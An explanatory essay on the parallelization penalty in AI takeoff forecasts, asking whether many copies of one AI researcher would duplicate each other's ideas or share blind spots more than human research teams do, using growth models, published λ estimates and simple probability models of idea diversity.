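# Homogeneity and the parallelization penalty for copies of an AI researcher

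## What is the parallelization penalty?

A copy of an AI model is one running instance of it. All copies share the same weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. If AI systems come to do the work of AI researchers, a company could put thousands or millions of copies to work on improving AI. Forecasters usually model these copies as a larger research staff. Because twice as many researchers seldom make twice as much progress, they apply a discount for the staff's size, called the parallelization penalty.

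The penalty comes from the economics of human research, and human researchers differ in what they know and how they think. Copies of one model differ far less. Many copies may produce the same idea, so that only the first adds anything (duplication), or all of them may miss an idea no matter how many look for it (a shared blind spot). It is an open question whether this homogeneity calls for a larger penalty than modellers now apply, and the answer affects how fast AI could improve itself.

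The discount matters because of a feedback loop, which the research organisation Forethought describes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). "Software" here means everything in AI other than hardware: network architectures, training methods, data, and the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and those copies do more research, which improves the software further. But improvements tend to get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. If the feedback loop is strong enough to outweigh this difficulty, progress accelerates even without more chips, causing a software intelligence explosion. Forethought argues that soon after full automation a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human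 ones today. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much those extra researchers would add.

Copies of an AI researcher would add less to progress than their number suggests. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, explains why by comparing research with the production of ordinary goods. Doubling the land, labour and machines that make ordinary goods at least doubles output, since people can do the same things twice. Doubling the number of researchers may not double the knowledge they produce, because two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper's worth of knowledge (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). More researchers speed up progress only as far as they can split the work into different useful tasks, carry these out at the same time and combine the results.

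Growth economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Many models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce would make an economy grow permanently faster. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fit the record. As the Jones model is usually stated, new knowledge depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, and a λ below 1 means that each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. Economists who built on the model called this effect "stepping on toes", and their standard example is firms racing each other to the same patent.

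### The law of motion

The Jones equation returns, with AI software in the place of knowledge, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model consists of three lines:

Ṡ = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α·(cC)^(1−α)

L = d·S

S is the level of AI software, and Ṡ is the rate at which it rises. R is research input, which combines L, the cognitive labour spent improving software, with C, the computing power available for experiments, which stays constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour in R. At α = 0.5, doubling labour alone multiplies R by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and a larger β means they get harder faster. The exponent λ sets the parallelization penalty, which is absent at λ = 1 and grows as λ falls. The letters a, b, c and d are constants that match the model to the growth rate at its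 starting point.

The third line completes the loop by making labour proportional to software. Forethought counts software as having doubled when the same computing power can run twice as many parallel copies. Software can also improve by making each copy cleverer or faster, and the model converts such gains into the number of extra copies that would speed up research equally. That number depends on how useful extra copies are. If they add little, it takes a great many of them to match a given gain in cleverness.

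From here it takes a few lines of algebra to find out whether progress accelerates. Since C is constant and L is proportional to S, research input R is proportional to S^α, and R^λ is proportional to S^(αλ). Putting this into the first equation and dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate of software:

Ṡ/S = constant × S^(αλ − β)

If αλ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If αλ is smaller, progress slows down. The ratio of the two is the returns to software R&D:

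r = λα/β

Progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. The ratio can also be estimated from data as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input, here the labour part, doubles. Multiplying the law of motion by S^(β−1) and summing over time shows that S^β grows in step with accumulated R^λ. If labour grows at a steady rate while the stock of computing power stays fixed, S is therefore proportional to L^(αλ/β), so each doubling of labour doubles software r times.

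Forethought's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. This produces an explosion, though a gentle one at first, because each doubling of software takes 2^(0.25−0.3), or about 0.97, times as long as the one before. If r stayed at 1.2, software would have to double twenty times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled. In the simulations, r falls as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do.

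Historical data can be used to estimate r, but they barely constrain λ by itself. If research input and software have both grown at steady rates and Ṡ/S has stayed constant, the growth in R^λ must have exactly offset the growth in S^β. λ/β must then equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input, so a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.25 fits the data as well as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.125. Forethought therefore estimates r separately from the penalty. It starts with Epoch's finding that the training efficiency of computer vision systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population, then adjusts the estimate up and down for several reasons. The penalty enters through the product p = λα, which determines how sharply progress speeds up, whereas r determines whether it speeds up at all. The median for p is 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6.

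The λ in the historical ratio describes human researchers. If copies had a lower λ and β were the same, r would fall in the same proportion.

### More copies and faster copies

A company with thirty times the thinking power could have thirty times as many researchers, or the same researchers thinking thirty times as fast. The penalty applies only to the first case. A single researcher who does a month's work in a day still builds each step on the one before, and has no colleague whose work could overlap.

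Forethought works through an example with both kinds of increase, in which AI replaces every human researcher at a company with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking at thirty times human speed. Here the discount applies only to the parallel part of labour, so L = L_parallel^λ, and the growth rate of software is proportional to L^α. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the arithmetic is as follows.

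- Thirty times as many researchers amount to 30^0.6 ≈ 7.7 times the effective labour. Since experiments have not multiplied along with them, the pace of progress rises by 7.7^0.5, which is 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8.
- Thirty times the thinking speed amounts to a full 30 times the effective labour, and the pace rises by 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5.

(The paper prints the first exponent as α raised to the power λ, but the figure of 2.8 follows from their product.) Together the two changes make software progress about 15 times as fast. Without the parallelization penalty, the same 900-fold increase in labour would have made it 30 times as fast, because the shortage of computing power for experiments alone reduces 900 to its square root. α and λ both represent limits on the return from extra researchers, but α accounts for that shortage, and λ accounts for whatever researchers lose by working side by side.

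More generally, N copies running at s times human speed supply N^λ·s units of effective labour. The 900-fold increase yields about 59 units if it goes into 900 copies at human speed, but about 231 if it goes into 30 copies at 30 times human speed. A company would therefore always prefer faster copies, but its choice is limited because a model has to compute its layers one after another, which restricts how fast any one copy can run. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited by Forethought, estimates that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking only 4 times as fast, along with a significant gain in capability. On those figures, most of the growth in raw thinking comes from extra copies, which are subject to the parallelization penalty.

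Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote both of Forethought's papers, made this distinction less clearly in the model of AI takeoff he built in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy. A reader commenting on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a critique of the model, noticed that the model applied its penalty to research output as a whole. The reader gave the example of an AI assistant that automates the coding, so that every researcher works twice as fast. Nobody has joined the team, so there is no additional parallel work to penalize. The objection seems right, and the 2025 example addresses it by treating speed separately.

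### Where the values come from

Modellers have used values of λ from 0.4 to 0.7, and published estimates for human research extend far lower. The table compares them. For each λ, the last column shows how fast one researcher would have to think to match a thousand ordinary ones, ignoring any shortage of experiments.

| λ | Where it appears | What it rests on | 1,000 researchers equal one at |
|---|---|---|---|
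| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | A best-guess default | 126× speed |
| 0.7 | Greenblatt's first estimate | Davidson's default | 126× speed |
| 0.6 | Forethought, August 2025 | Judgement | 63× speed |
| about 0.5 | AI Futures Model | No measurement on AI copies | 32× speed |
| 0.4 | A harsh case in forecasters' debates | A recollection of software engineering studies | 16× speed |
| about 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, 2020 | Pooled studies of human research | 4× speed |
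| 0.02 to 0.13 | Besiroglu, 2020 | Human research in machine learning | 1.1× to 2.5× speed |

Davidson's 0.7 is now mainly of historical interest, but later values derive from it. The notes to the model cited Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 study of returns to machine learning research. According to *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, the cited page does not support a penalty as mild as 0.7. Besiroglu's estimates range from 0.02 to 0.13. The study contrasts them with a figure of about 0.2 from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis of many economic studies.

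Those numbers are probably not equivalent to λ in Forethought's equations. If they were, every modeller in the table would be far too optimistic. A λ of 0.1 would make a thousand researchers worth one researcher working at double speed, which is hard to reconcile with any large laboratory's decision to hire. Besides the effect of people getting in each other's way, the low estimates probably include other limits, such as shortages of equipment or computing power, which Forethought models with a separate exponent. It may therefore be fairer to compare Sequeira and Neves's 0.2 with Forethought's combined exponent αλ, which is 0.3, a modest gap.

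Greenblatt adopted the 0.7 to estimate whether software alone could sustain an explosion. Quality-adjusted labour on language models had been roughly doubling each year, so with the penalty, effective labour grew by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, a year. In later discussion, Davidson leaned towards 0.4 and said there was little evidence for any particular value. Greenblatt replied that 0.4 could not hold all the way down to a team of one, since a thousand researchers would then equal a single average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. Greenblatt found 0.4 more reasonable for the step from a hundred researchers to a thousand, where it implies only that the larger team equals the smaller one sped up 2.5 times. Greenblatt's own median for the relevant team sizes fell to about 0.55.

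By August 2025 Davidson and his co-author had settled on 0.6. A footnote in Forethought's paper reads, "We're not aware of good evidence about the value of this parameter," and refers the reader to the notes on the 2023 model.

The AI Futures Model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), applies the penalty differently, to extra copies working as coders but not to improvements in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. It takes roughly the square root of coding labour (a λ of about 0.5) and combines the result with computing power to find how many experiments a company can complete. It then multiplies that total by research taste. The modellers say that only some of their parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. One of them, replying to a suggestion that AIs might coordinate better than people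 do, agreed that the model should ideally have different penalties for AI and human labour. The AI Futures Project, which produced the model, has since added AI companies' revenue and the amount by which AI assistance multiplies researchers' output as anchors for its forecasts of when AI will automate coding. In 2026 one of the modellers still described the conversion from parallel to serial work as a square root.

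METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, presents a simpler descendant that drops λ as a separate quantity. It gives labour a single exponent that covers both its importance relative to computing power and the diminishing returns to adding more of it. The note's ranges for this exponent run from about 0.1 to 0.35, which overlaps with Forethought's range for αλ. The overlap is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", so the figures partly come from the same sources. Kwa also applies the exponent to human labour that automation has made more productive, assuming that people remain the bottleneck, and the model does not cover a staff made up wholly of copies.

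None of the values in the table comes from an experiment on copies of an AI model. The low ones come from statistics on human researchers, and the higher ones come from judgements about human laboratories by forecasters, most of whom have read one another's work. A thousand researchers working in parallel are equivalent to about 126 if the value is 0.7, and about 16 if it is 0.4.

### One exponent for all team sizes

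Greenblatt's objection to 0.4 points to a weakness in the formula as well as in the number. With a constant λ of 0.6, every doubling of the staff multiplies effective labour by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, whether the staff goes from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. An exponent that fits human laboratories fairly well might still be badly wrong for the populations in these forecasts. Forethought considers a rise from 30,000 AI researchers to 30 million, and no laboratory has ever had a staff in that range.

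Trammell argues that the extrapolation must fail somewhere. For example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes. They would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and some of these steps have to wait for others. If λ were constant, however, enough engineers could do it in ten minutes, or even in one.

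In his alternative, effective research input equals whichever is scarcer: the researchers and equipment, or what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work among them and combining the results. Parallelization technology therefore sets a ceiling on effective input. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting engineers test many changes at once. But developing better tools is also a research problem, and if the number of copies grows faster than the ceiling, the surplus copies add nothing. In that case, we cannot tell from past growth whether or when an explosion would occur, because human researchers may never have come near the ceiling.

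There is little evidence on whether a ceiling or a λ that shrinks as teams grow is the better description, but experiments to gather it have become practical now that AI agents can do research tasks. Trammell, who writes that the parameter "has barely been studied", proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents one well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how far each population gets in a fixed period. Fixing the period is meant to help distinguish the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a problem on which researchers have already made progress, since historical data combine the two effects. The results would show the population size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or spend their effort on coordination, and how far better tools for organising them could increase that size.

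## Would copies suffer the same penalty as human researchers?

Forecasters take λ from human research, where one exponent covers several losses. As a field grows, it has to recruit less able people. Researchers repeat each other's work, sometimes because rivals keep their results secret. They also spend more time coordinating, and some steps can't begin until others have finished. Copies of one model would avoid some of these losses but not others, and they would probably repeat each other's work more than people do. The right value for copies could therefore be higher or lower than the human one.

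### Weaker recruits

Employers tend to hire the most able researchers first, so each expansion brings in people somewhat less able than those already at work. The share of the US labour force working in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that this effect lowered the average ability of researchers by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. A later version, which covers the years to 2021, estimates a fall of 52.6% (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026).

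They inferred ability from earnings. In their model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers, based on what each path offers them. Earnings among researchers have spread out since 1960, as one would expect if the profession now takes in less able people than it used to. Researchers who left the profession had also been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of leaving or entering are less able than the average researcher. Most of the estimated fall in average ability comes from the growth of college education, while the share of graduates who choose research declined.

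Patents show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations to their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, adjusting for grant year. Ekerdt and Wu note that this could partly reflect experience, because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. They also cite evidence that the average IQ of new doctoral students in Denmark fell substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrolment.

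Three times as many researchers, with 51% of the former average ability, supply roughly 3 × 0.51 ≈ 1.5 times as much quality-weighted labour. Dilution alone could therefore have the same effect as an exponent of about 0.4 on the number of researchers, even if no researchers duplicated each other's work.

But not all of this belongs in λ. Ekerdt and Wu apply λ to labour already adjusted for ability. A study that only counts researchers may mistake dilution for a low λ, or for a high β, the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu argue that earlier studies overestimated β in this way, and that correcting the error multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85 in a broad class of models. Either mistake makes the returns r = λα/β too low for a workforce whose average ability never falls. However, the factor of 1.85 describes the whole American economy over about six decades,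 and a few AI companies competing for a small number of exceptional people could face a quite different rate of dilution.

Copies escape this loss completely, because the millionth copy is exactly as able as the first.

### Duplicated work and secrecy

Outright duplication seems to be rare among human researchers. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. Better data from structural biology give a similar figure. Structural biologists deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had independently worked on closely related proteins. This happened with 2.9%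 of proteins from 1999 to 2017. The rate was far lower for American patents, with 1,329 rulings on who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

Duplication at these rates would hardly lower λ. Suppose 3% of projects are wasted repeats, and doubling the number of researchers raises this to 6%. Useful output then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.94/0.97, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.95. Forethought's λ of 0.6 implies a factor of only about 1.5.

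Important ideas attract more competition. Hill and Stein found that the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. To illustrate, Clancy supposes that an important project has a 10% chance of being scooped in a given year. If 10% of projects were wasted and doubling the staff raised this to 20%, λ would be about 0.83. Improvements to AI software may be closer to this case, since many laboratories want the same ones. The counts also leave out partial overlap and the time people spend checking for earlier work or switching to a less promising topic to avoid a race. Even so, they suggest that most of the human penalty comes from something other than two people having the same idea.

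Human researchers may collide so rarely because they differ, in which case the low rate is weak evidence about copies. Clancy describes how the First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in the Central Powers. Journals from the other side arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85%. The titles of the two groups' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended, which suggests that the groups were not bound to make the same discoveries. Soviet and American mathematics also developed apart during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

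Two groups of copies, cut off from each other in the same way, would start with identical knowledge and habits. Their work might still diverge as each group built on its own results, but they would lack the differences in training and interests that human groups have from the start. In this respect, copies should do worse than people, perhaps much worse.

Secrecy between rivals explains only some of the duplication among humans. When the American patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, rather than when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%, according to a study by Lück and colleagues that Clancy cites. Copies within one company can read each other's notes as soon as they are written, so secrecy should cause almost no duplication among them. Copies at competing companies would still not know each other's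 unpublished results. A λ estimated from a whole field of human research would include the effect of secrecy, so a λ for a single company should leave most of that effect out.

### Coordination and waiting

Large human organisations also lose effort to management. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine the company in the paper's worked example, which has 30 copies of each employee working at 30 times human speed. One researcher expected large gains from better organisation. In human companies, executives slow the flow of information, and parts of the company pursue work of doubtful value because their interests differ from the company's. Copies might avoid some of this because they share weights, and a company could also have many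 more supervisors. But the researcher suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run anyway.

Shared weights would make each exchange between copies easier but might not reduce the number of exchanges. If every team had to keep in touch with every other, 30 teams would have 435 pairs and 1,000 teams would have 499,500. Human companies use hierarchies to avoid most of these contacts, and copies would need some equivalent. Copies probably have an advantage over human researchers, but the interviews include only one person's opinion about its size.

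Copies have no such advantage when they have to wait for results. Most interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. Small experiments would speed up more, because they are often limited by how fast people can write the code. But they can't always replace large ones. One researcher noted that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

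Some thinking has to happen in order, even when no experiments are involved. *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?*, a forum post estimating how many copies of the first such systems could be run, gives the example of a mathematics olympiad problem. One person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, should find it easy, but a billion people with one second each could not solve it. This limit applies to copies as well as humans, and would apply even if every copy were different. If the delay comes from waiting for computing power, Forethought's α already accounts for it.

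The interviewees guessed that overall progress in the imagined company might be 2 to 20 times as fast. That range is too wide to constrain λ much.

### A firm of Avas

The case for copies depends heavily on the dilution of human talent. The issue came up in the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a post announcing a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author who posts as cdkg. The paper's default assumption was that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power, with an exponent γ (gamma) of 1. A commenter objected that running two AI systems in parallel is not like hiring two people, because each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, "while each AI is an identical clone". The commenter added that OpenAI's results show accuracy rising only linearly as computing power rises exponentially.

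cdkg replied that copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task was a poor comparison. Then cdkg proposed a thought experiment. Ava is a talented machine learning researcher at a top laboratory, and a machine can duplicate her. Would *n* copies of Ava contribute more than *n* additional engineers? The copies arrive with no new ideas or training, but engineers can retrain and think of new things. Hiring, by contrast, draws from a fixed pool, so the later recruits are on average further and further below Ava's level. cdkg concluded that γ is approximately 1.

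The commenter accepted that a couple of extra Avas might raise output almost in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. A large software company staffed entirely by Avas, the commenter argued, would be "a literal groupthink factory", with all her biases and blind spots built into everything it did. The commenter thought scientific progress usually comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people, and asked whether five instances of ChatGPT would produce final ideas five times as good as those from one.

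Ekerdt and Wu's estimates support cdkg's premise that recruits get weaker. If the average recruit is half as productive as Ava, a hundred Avas outproduce a hundred recruits as long as their likeness wastes less than half of the Avas' output. But this kind of argument shows only that copies would suffer a lighter penalty than recruits, not that γ is close to 1, because the Avas would still have to coordinate and wait for experiments.

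The two sides were also measuring different things. cdkg asked about "quality-weighted research effort", which is an input, while the commenter asked about the final ideas. Two Avas working on the same idea put in twice the effort of one but produce no more knowledge, so γ can equal 1 while λ is far below 1.

How much an Ava firm would miss depends on whether Ava could have made other people's discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton held that simultaneous discovery is the rule, as Brooke recounts in the *London Review of Books*. On his view, most discoveries seem to belong to one person only because the others stopped once somebody had succeeded, so if Darwin had not found natural selection, someone else would have. If Merton was right, researchers with different backgrounds converge on the same results, and replacing them with copies of one good researcher loses little. Lists of simultaneous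 discoveries can't settle whether he was right. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, and critics attacked the list as vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

Counts of duplication support Merton's view only for discoveries whose importance is obvious in advance. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so within 20 years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. Clancy therefore thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

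A firm of Avas would probably do well on problems that every laboratory already considers important. It would be worse at finding ideas that look unpromising to someone with Ava's training, and adding more Avas would not help. A less able recruit who thinks such an idea is worth trying could help the firm more than another Ava. The commenter's objection is strong if AI progress depends on a few such surprising ideas, but cdkg's argument is stronger if progress comes mostly from careful work on known problems.

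### A million copies and twenty insights

The same disagreement came up in an earlier exchange about *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?* The post estimated that around 2050 the computing power used to train such a system could run about a million copies of it, each thinking 100 times as fast as a human. A commenter replied that each human learns from a tiny and unique part of the available information. The commenter argued that AI instances trained on nearly the same data would instead think alike, and might together have no more creative capability than a single AI able to handle more at once.

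The answer was that a million copies of one person "could still get a heck of a lot done". This is surely true, but it is compatible with almost any penalty. With a λ of 0.6, a million copies do the work of about 4,000 independent researchers, and with a λ of 0.3 they do the work of about 63. Either team would achieve a great deal, but progress would be much faster with the first. The original objection also concerned only creativity. Much of research is writing code and running tests, where it hardly matters that every worker thinks alike, as long as each has a different job.

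The same reply made two better points. An AI trained on the writing of billions of people might contain many of their ways of thinking, so one model could be more varied than one person. Copies could also diverge if they kept separate memories and learned from different problems. Ava lacks the first advantage, so she is a somewhat misleading stand-in for a language model. But a model that contains many ways of thinking may still use the same one each time it is asked a given question.

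In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compared imaginary companies with different numbers of researchers and amounts of time. They argued that if a company with fewer and slower researchers would make much less progress than today's laboratories, a company with many fast, automated researchers should make much more. In the discussion, a commenter agreed with most of this but warned that 1,000 research groups in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. The difficulty of managing the groups and combining their results might also grow faster than the number of groups. The commenter still expected progress to become 10 times as fast, rather than the 20 times under discussion.

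If one group alone would have found one insight, then in this example a thousand times as many groups find 20 times as many insights. Solving 1,000^λ = 20 gives a λ of about 0.43. That would be a heavy penalty, though slightly lighter than the 0.4 some forecasters already use as their harsh case. According to one reply in the discussion, a λ of 0.4 would make 50 times as many workers equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed, but the imagined AIs would also think 50 times as fast, and the penalty does not apply to that speedup.

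The example doesn't specify how many insights 10,000 groups would find. If they found 54, λ would still be about 0.43, and duplication would have slowed the copies' progress without stopping it. If they found only the same 20, every copy would miss the same remaining insights, and extra groups would add nothing, which no constant λ above zero could describe.

### The net change in λ

If each loss is a power of the team's size, the exponents can be added. For example, if one cause reduces the output of N researchers by a factor of N^0.05 and another by a factor of N^0.15, together they reduce it by a factor of N^0.20. λ is 1 minus the sum of the exponents. The table adds the exponents for a human staff with Forethought's λ of 0.6 and for two possible teams of copies at a single company. The 0.05 for human duplication comes from the rates above. The other entries are assumptions chosen to show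 how the total can change.

| Cause of loss | Human staff | Copies, mild overlap | Copies, heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication, including from secrecy | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Weaker recruits | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordination | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Steps that must run in order | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Resulting λ** | **0.60** | **0.75** | **0.45** |
| Effective size of a team of 1,000 | 63 | 178 | 22 |

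The human entry for weaker recruits is far smaller than the economy-wide calculation suggests. That calculation gave an exponent of about 0.4, and therefore a loss of about 0.6, which is more than the whole penalty in Forethought's model. Some of that loss may belong in β, as Ekerdt and Wu argue, or an AI laboratory may dilute its talent more slowly than the economy does. A larger entry would make copies compare better with humans, because copies avoid this loss entirely.

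On these assumptions, and with no gain in coordination, copies do better than humans as long as their loss from duplication stays below 0.20. At that level, each doubling of the team multiplies its useful output by 1.74 instead of 2, if duplication is the only loss. Copies could lose far more to duplication than human researchers do and still match them.

The answer may also change with the size of the team. The first few copies of an excellent researcher can take on separate projects, and they replace weaker recruits, so λ could well be higher than for humans. With a million copies, the obvious projects have run out, and the remaining ones may depend on ideas that no copy is inclined to try. The commenter who called the Ava firm a groupthink factory conceded the point about small teams, and cdkg's reply doesn't rule out the one about large teams.

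## How does likeness among copies reduce research output?

The losses from duplicated ideas and from shared errors need separate calculations, because the first depends on how many different ideas the copies produce between them and the second on how often they are wrong together.

### Duplicated ideas

Suppose that a model has M possible ideas for speeding up training and is equally likely to propose any of them. N copies each propose one idea without consulting the others. One copy misses a particular idea with probability 1 − 1/M, so all N copies miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. Adding up over all M ideas gives the expected number of different ideas:

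D = M(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

If M is 1,000, then 100 copies find about 95 ideas, 1,000 copies find about 632, and 10,000 copies find nearly all 1,000, so another 10,000 copies would add almost nothing.

No constant λ fits this curve. λ, the percentage by which D grows when the team grows by 1%, is about 0.95 at 100 copies, 0.58 at 1,000 and almost zero at 10,000. An experiment with 1,000 copies would seem to confirm Forethought's value of 0.6, even though larger teams would soon run out of new ideas.

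Likeness causes the loss here because every copy draws on the same 1,000 ideas. Ten schools of 1,000 researchers, each with its own separate set of 1,000 ideas, would together find about 6,320 ideas, while 10,000 copies would find 1,000. Real schools' ideas overlap, so this is an upper limit on what variety could add in this example.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate M from the number of repeats. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) compare this to catching fish and throwing them back. The sooner the same fish turn up again, the fewer fish the pond holds. They had GPT-4 generate about 1,200 ideas for products that students could buy for under $50, and counted an idea as a repeat if its text was very similar to an earlier one. They estimated that GPT-4 could generate about 3,700 distinct ideas with a plain prompt, and about 4,700 with a prompt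 that made it work in several steps.

These estimates are sensitive to small differences in the number of repeats. By the formula, a pool of 3,700 ideas should produce about 175 repeats in 1,200 tries, and a pool of 4,700 should produce about 141. GPT-4 could also see its earlier ideas as it wrote new ones, so separate copies would probably have repeated each other more. The method also can't detect shared blind spots, which are ideas that the model never proposes.

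The size of the pool probably varies a lot between tasks and models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 4,000 generated research ideas included only about 200 different ones. By contrast, in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), the range of product ideas kept growing as their number rose from 100 to 1,000, with no plateau. That pool could still be limited, since a pool of 3,700 ideas would yield about 876 different ones in the first 1,000 tries.

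### Common ideas and rare ones

A model probably proposes a few obvious ideas often and many others only occasionally. Word frequencies have this pattern, which linguists describe with Zipf's law: a word's frequency is proportional to 1/i^a, where i is its rank by frequency and a is a constant.

Suppose ideas follow the same law, with a above 1 and an endless list of ever rarer ideas. The probability of proposing the i-th most common idea is then C/i^a, where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. N copies will probably have found an idea if N times its probability exceeds 1, which is true for ranks up to about (CN)^(1/a). The number of different ideas therefore grows in proportion to N^(1/a), which has the same form as the parallelization penalty, with λ = 1/a.

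Linguists know the result as Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text. *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law* (Boytsov, 2017) derives it in a few lines. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2010) shows that when a is below 1, the number of different words eventually grows in proportion to the length of the text. When a is close to 1, the exponent changes slowly with length, so a value measured on a short text would be misleading for a long one.

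The table compares 1,000 equally likely ideas with an endless list for which a = 2.

| Copies | Different ideas, if 1,000 are equally likely | Different ideas, from an endless list with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 437 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,381 |

With the endless list, about 61% of the copies propose the most obvious idea, and two copies chosen at random agree 40% of the time, so small teams do very badly. But the list never runs out, and each hundredfold increase in copies yields about ten times as many ideas. Beyond a little over half a million copies, a team finds more ideas with the endless list than with the 1,000 equally likely ideas. How often two copies agree is therefore a poor guide to how a very large team would perform, which depends on the rare ideas.

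If duplication were the only loss, λ = 0.6 would correspond to a ≈ 1.67, and λ = 0.4 to a = 2.5. The larger of the two duplication losses assumed earlier, a factor of N^0.35, corresponds to a ≈ 1.5.

A model's research ideas may not follow Zipf's law. Lü and colleagues checked their formula on 35 data sets, including words in books, keywords in journals and cases of influenza, but none contained ideas from an AI. The derivation also assumes independent draws from an endless list. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), Heaps' law typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, and vocabulary grows more and more slowly in very long texts.

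Research ideas could behave the same way. If the list in the table stopped after 1,000 ideas, 10,000 copies would still find about 132 of them, almost as many as with an endless list. A million copies would find only about 830, compared with 1,381 from an endless list. An experiment with thousands of agents could therefore measure a steady λ of about 0.5 and show almost no sign of the ceiling.

### Errors that copies share

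Now suppose that N copies all answer the same question, and a company relies on the average or majority of their answers. The danger here is that they are all wrong together. To measure it, score each copy 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p be the probability that it is right, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two copies. Each score has variance p(1−p), and each pair has covariance ρp(1−p). The variance of the team's average score is

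p(1−p)/N × (1 + (N−1)ρ)

For a team of N_eff independent members, it would be p(1−p)/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s, because people sampled from the same group tend to give similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of AI agents. If ρ is zero, N_eff equals N. For any fixed ρ above zero, N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, and it approaches this limit quickly as copies are added. At ρ = 0.1, the limit is 10, nine copies count as 5, and a hundred count as about 9.2.

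Copies that never communicate and that each sample an answer at random are uncorrelated on any single problem, but they are correlated across a set of problems because some problems are harder for the model than others. If one copy fails, the problem is probably a hard one, so another copy will probably fail too. The correlation is the variance of the success rate across problems, divided by p(1−p), where p is now the average success rate.

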